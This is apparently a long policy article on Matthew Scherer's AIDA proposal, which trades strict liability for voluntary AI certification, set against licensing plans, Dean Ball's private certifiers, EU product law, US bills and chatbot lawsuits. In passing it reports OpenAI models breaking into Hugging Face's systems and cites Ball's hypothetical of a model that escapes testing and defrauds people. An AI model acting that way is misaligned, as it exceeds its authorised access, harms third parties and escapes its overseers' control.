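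A solvent company selling diagnostic software to hospitals would have much less choice about certification. The hospitals would also be strictly liable, as operators, and might refuse to buy uncertified software. Scherer observed, when discussing how courts treat new technology, that some companies may leave an industry if strict liability applies to it. For this company, the Agency's refusal to certify its software could amount to a ban. Certification would remain optional for companies with too few assets to worry about a large judgment, which are the companies a regulator would most want to include.

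The costs would also weigh more heavily on small firms, since Google could easily afford a $5 million process but many start-ups could not. Yavar Bathaee, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), argued that strict liability and detailed transparency rules would both create barriers for smaller firms. Bathaee preferred a sliding scale that makes liability easier to establish when a system is opaque or runs without supervision. That would avoid a sharp divide between certified and uncertified products, but judges would have to assess how transparent each system is, a task Scherer wanted to give to specialists.

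AIDA makes strict liability the default, so a certificate that limits a company's liability to negligence is a real benefit under the statute. A company might also object, however, that negligence is no reward if courts would apply it anyway. If negligence was already the rule before enactment, the certificate would only restore the company's earlier position, after it had paid for testing and disclosed its code, and the industry would have little reason to support the bill. But if courts already held AI companies strictly liable, a certificate would relieve them of an existing burden.

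Scherer noted that strict liability for an AI system depends partly on whether a court treats the system as a product, to which strict liability can apply, or as a service, to which it usually doesn't. American courts have traditionally hesitated to call software a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains.

### Is a chatbot a product?

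In *Garcia*, the leading ruling so far, a federal court in Florida refused in May 2025 to dismiss the mother's claim that a defective design made Character.AI strictly liable. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that the court explicitly rejected the company's categorical argument about software. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the court treated Character.AI as a product because the alleged harms came from the app's design. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not decide whether the design was defective. *The warning label*, from the newsletter scenarica, reports that the case settled before an appeal court could review the ruling.

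California courts are now considering the question. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases over psychological harm that plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT, the National Law Review reports. The plaintiffs in one ChatGPT suit, *Raine*, argue that the chatbot was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). That test doesn't depend on whether OpenAI was careful. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that the families were still in litigation on 1 December 2026.

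Plaintiffs can also win without having software classified as a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In August 2025, a jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, which Haykel describes as the first such verdict against a maker of autonomous vehicles in the United States. Certified companies would therefore still have reason to worry about lawsuits, though two verdicts are little evidence of how often victims of AI could prove negligence.

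Foreseeability, which worried Scherer, remains in dispute. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI might avoid even strict liability, because a court could find that the gunman's crime broke the causal link. Yao explains that California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

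Some of the new cases fall largely outside AIDA's liability rules. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims about safety. AIDA's certificate would limit tort claims, so it probably wouldn't block suits about deceptive marketing, though OpenAI could cite the Agency's finding in its defence. Iowa also sued over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Scherer would exempt testing that follows the rules from strict liability, but this wouldn't necessarily protect a developer from a state's claim under another law.

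### Bills in Congress and law in Europe

The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced on 29 September 2025, would let victims sue AI developers in federal court for negligence, broken warranties or defective products. Its strict liability is narrower than AIDA's. A victim who blames a defective design would normally have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable, safer design. Under Scherer's proposal, the company behind an uncertified system would have to pay for the harm even if no safer design existed.

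The bill also treats safety rules differently than AIDA does. A court could consider a developer's compliance with them, but could still find the product defective. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the victim could recover from the business that used the system, called the deployer. A deployer that did nothing wrong could leave the case if the developer was able to pay, so the bill would reach other companies' assets more selectively than AIDA would.

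A year later, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley had said his bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, which is all AIDA would require plaintiffs to prove even against a certified company. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm instead urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

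In early 2025, the European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove fault. But it had revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI. As adopted, the revised directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. Unlike AIDA, the directive doesn't let a company turn a claim over a defective AI product into a negligence claim by having the product certified as safe beforehand.

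## From optional certification to licensing, and back

Legal scholars including Danaher and Yao have discussed Scherer's article. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski cites it in a footnote with three other works that call for "risk regulation" of AI, which mostly tries to reduce harm in advance. She does not discuss AIDA's certificates or its two liability rules there. Kaminski objects that risk regulation usually fails to compensate the injured. This objection applies less to AIDA than to most such laws, because AIDA would still let injured people sue.

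Several later proposals that resemble AIDA have other acknowledged sources. Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) called for a federal agency a year after Scherer's article appeared, but did not cite the article. Tutt acknowledged the influence of a 2014 paper by Ryan Calo that proposed a Federal Robotics Commission. Both Tutt and Scherer drew on David Vladeck's work on liability, which may explain some of the resemblance.

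In 2023, a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the White House, produced a guide to the regulatory options, *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, which cites Tutt and Kaminski but not Scherer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), comes much closer to AIDA's bargain. It doesn't cite Scherer either, and names Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* as one of its largest sources of inspiration. The work of Tutt, NAIAC and Ball resembles AIDA, but nobody can show that AIDA influenced it.

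### The turn to licensing

AIDA bans nothing, whereas Tutt wanted to ban the sale of certain classes of algorithm until an agency had approved them. Tutt's agency would sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them, leave most alone, and set performance standards for the dangerous ones. It might require evidence, with 95% statistical confidence, that a self-driving car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American driving in 2012. The agency could approve the car for highways only and penalise anyone who used it elsewhere.

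Tutt's main evidence is the history of the Food and Drug Administration. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine without testing it for toxicity. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people, most of them children. Congress responded by giving the FDA power to review new drugs before sale. Tutt wanted an agency for algorithms in place before a similar disaster. This history explains how the FDA got its power, but it is weaker evidence that approval would work for AI. The FDA already knew that the solvent was a deadly poison, whereas nobody has a comparably simple test for a general-purpose model.

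Licensing became a prominent idea in Congress after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* quotes Altman calling for an agency to license the development of large models, and notes that Microsoft also wanted licences for the most powerful ones. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, proposed an "FDA-like" regime (Carpenter 2024).

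In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test models before release and report incidents. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue, so a licence, unlike AIDA's certificate, would not have protected companies from lawsuits.

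A "certification" bill could still impose duties on everyone it covered. Akin Gump's *Sen. John Thune (R-SD) Unveils AI Certification Bill* (2023) describes one that would have required companies deploying "critical-impact" AI to assess its risks and report to the Commerce Department.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed licensing scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model planned to use more than some large amount of computation. The application would cover the model's details, a training timetable, estimates of how its abilities would grow, and proof of security measures. During training, the regulator would set specific requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. After training, the developer would run the experiments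 and the regulator would verify the results. Only then could the developer release the model, under stated conditions and with continuing safety duties.

### For and against requiring permission

Licensing can restrain even companies that couldn't pay damages, because it keeps unapproved products off the market whether or not the companies fear a lawsuit. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a related point about rich companies, which can treat fines as a routine business expense. By contrast, a drug company can't sell a new drug without satisfying the FDA. Requiring permission before training also addresses dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, such as theft of the model or reckless use inside the company.

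*Certified Safe* points to the safety of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than ten million flights a year. But regulators know far more about why aircraft crash than about why AI models misbehave. *Certified Safe* itself lists two unsolved problems: deciding everything that must be shown about a model before release, and designing experiments that reliably show it.

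AIDA's Agency would face the same problems, but its mistakes would have different consequences. If a licensing body wrongly rejected a safe model, nobody could use it, whereas under AIDA the company could still sell it and accept strict liability. If the regulator wrongly approved a dangerous model, AIDA would make it harder for victims to win in court, while a licence would do so only if it also limited liability. Tutt expected developers to want such a limit, in the form of federal rules that override state law and later lawsuits.

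Licensing could also protect established companies from competition. The NAIAC working group warned that it might leave fewer people able to develop, use or even assess the most advanced models. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, from the free-market R Street Institute, also opposes licensing. Ball is less worried about this risk in AI than in other industries, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. But OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing in 2023, which makes that argument harder to accept.

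Ball mainly fears that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would all lobby a central regulator to hold back AI products that compete with them. Congress might also underfund it. Ball's example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Despite support from both parties, the bureau has long lacked adequate funding and modern computers. These objections also apply to AIDA's Agency, but a captured or underfunded Agency could do less damage because companies wouldn't need its permission to sell. The AI Now Institute, though sympathetic to FDA-style rules, also warns of "check-box certification" and of opportunities for industry to capture the regulator.

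### The return of the bargain

Ball would again offer developers protection from some lawsuits in return for voluntary certification. A government commission would license several private certifiers, which would write their own standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Developers could choose which certifier to use. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm caused by people who misuse its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

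Suppose a criminal uses a certified chatbot to swindle a pensioner, who can prove that the developer carelessly left out an ordinary safeguard. The pensioner could sue for negligence under AIDA, but under Ball's plan the claim would fail unless the developer was grossly negligent. If the chatbot had no certificate, AIDA would make the developer strictly liable (although a court might still blame only the criminal), while Ball's plan would leave existing law in place. Ball's plan therefore offers a larger reward for certification than AIDA does, but no new penalty for going without it.

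Ball justifies the immunity by comparing AI to telephones and electricity. A phone company doesn't compensate people whom its customers defraud, and Ball thinks no company could pay for every misuse of machine intelligence. But a chatbot may write the swindler's words rather than just carry them as a phone line does, so its developer has more opportunity to prevent the fraud.

Ball's argument about whom victims would sue is more convincing. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, even if it had done little wrong. AIDA's joint liability would make this problem worse for suppliers of uncertified systems, although it would help victims get compensation.

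The immunity would not cover a company's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of an OpenAI model that escapes a test and starts defrauding people, and says the company should probably be liable. The plan would therefore not have protected OpenAI from liability after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

Ball wants to certify companies, not individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly. That avoids much of AIDA's difficulty with new versions, but an auditor could approve a company's procedures and still miss a dangerous model. Certifiers would also compete for business, and companies might choose the most lenient one. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. The commission might hesitate to do this if one certifier covered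 most of the industry, because careful companies would lose their protection too.

In Ball's federal version, Congress would appoint some of the commissioners. That would need to change, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress cannot itself appoint officials who exercise significant executive power. Ball also suggests a way to narrow the immunity, which could end at, for example, $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, the developer would get at most a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. This would suit catastrophic risks better than full immunity.

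In 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar plan in California, SB 813. In an early version, the state attorney general would designate private certifiers, and developers could use certification as a defence in suits over personal injury or property damage. Texas enacted a more limited protection the same year. A company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows a federal risk-management framework. Only the state attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence doesn't affect ordinary injury suits.

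Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools to serve clients. A developer would have to publish technical documentation but would not need to have the tool certified. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly, and clients could still sue the professional for malpractice.

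In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, kept AIDA's penalty of strict, joint and several liability and applied it to AI systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Developers could qualify for a "safe harbour" from strict liability by building weaker, narrower or less autonomous systems. His proposal rewards companies for avoiding dangerous designs, whereas AIDA rewards them for persuading an agency that their designs are safe. Aguirre also wanted hard limits on computing power, which would forbid some systems outright.

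| Proposal | Who certifies or approves? | Optional? | What does it buy? | What follows without it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | Federal agency | Yes | Liability only for negligence | Strict, joint and several liability | Academic proposal, never enacted |
| *Certified Safe* | Federal regulator | No, above a computing threshold | Permission to train, then to release | No legal training or release | Research proposal |
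| Ball | Private bodies that government licenses | Yes | Immunity from most suits over misuse | Existing tort law | Research proposal |
| SB 813, early version | Private bodies that California designates | Yes | A defence in injury and property suits | Existing tort law | Introduced in 2025 |
| RISE Act | Nobody; developer publishes documentation | Yes | Protection when professionals use the tool | Existing tort law | Introduced in 2025 |
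| Aguirre | No certificate; depends on the system's design | Yes, within computing limits | Relief from strict liability | Strict, joint and several liability | Policy proposal |

### What governments have adopted

The European Union has made checks compulsory for some AI products. Under the AI Act, makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before selling them. Most will assess their own systems against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration and add the CE mark used on other European products. Outside bodies will examine some systems, including certain biometric ones and AI in products that already need an independent check.

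A maker that skips the assessment can't legally sell the system, so the rule is stricter than AIDA's. But in most cases no official will have tested the product, and the assessment gives the maker no immunity if the product is defective. The National Law Review reported that an EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and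 industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The companies have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. These dates come from a White House statement that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

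The auditors would bring some of the outside scrutiny that Scherer wanted, but each company will hire its own auditors. A voluntary accord also cannot give companies immunity under state tort law. A court might treat a company's failure to meet the accord's standards as evidence of negligence, so signing could slightly increase the company's legal exposure.

A separate executive order in 2026 called for a voluntary programme led by the National Security Agency to test models' hacking abilities before release. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, describes the order in an article on the draft Great American AI Act. The bill, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require companies to be more transparent and would override some state AI laws, as the Cato Institute explains. Bullock calls the bill the best federal framework yet for the safety of the most advanced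 AI, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law.

### Scherer's later work

Scherer practiced employment law, representing both employers and employees, before leading the workers' rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. He now works at the Open Markets Institute on how the government should handle the bursting of the AI bubble without another taxpayer-funded bailout.

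In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (2026), Scherer argues that policymakers have accepted the industry's claims that AI will soon transform the economy and are overlooking a financial danger. Large technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and were increasingly borrowing to do so. Many of the loans for data centres will fall due within a few years. Scherer concludes that a crash is increasingly likely, even if AI transforms the economy, but more slowly than investors expect.

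Scherer also argues that large language models merely predict the text that a user expects, so their errors are intrinsic, and that linking models as agents often amplifies those errors. He says AI has produced no measurable gain in productivity across the economy, and cites a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers by 19%.

His account of what AI can do is badly out of date. As early as 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with proof search, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check. A proof checker rejects any step that is merely plausible, so the system had to do more than produce convincing text. Agents can also succeed at complicated tasks despite making errors, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

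Neither example shows how much AI has raised productivity across the economy. Scherer's financial warning doesn't depend on his view of the technology, because a data-centre loan can come due before even a very capable system brings in enough revenue to repay it.

The essay does not mention AIDA, so it gives no reason to think that Scherer has withdrawn the proposal. He could doubt AI's abilities and still support AIDA, because an unreliable program in a hospital can injure patients even if it never transforms the economy, and AIDA would give its maker a reason to have it tested.
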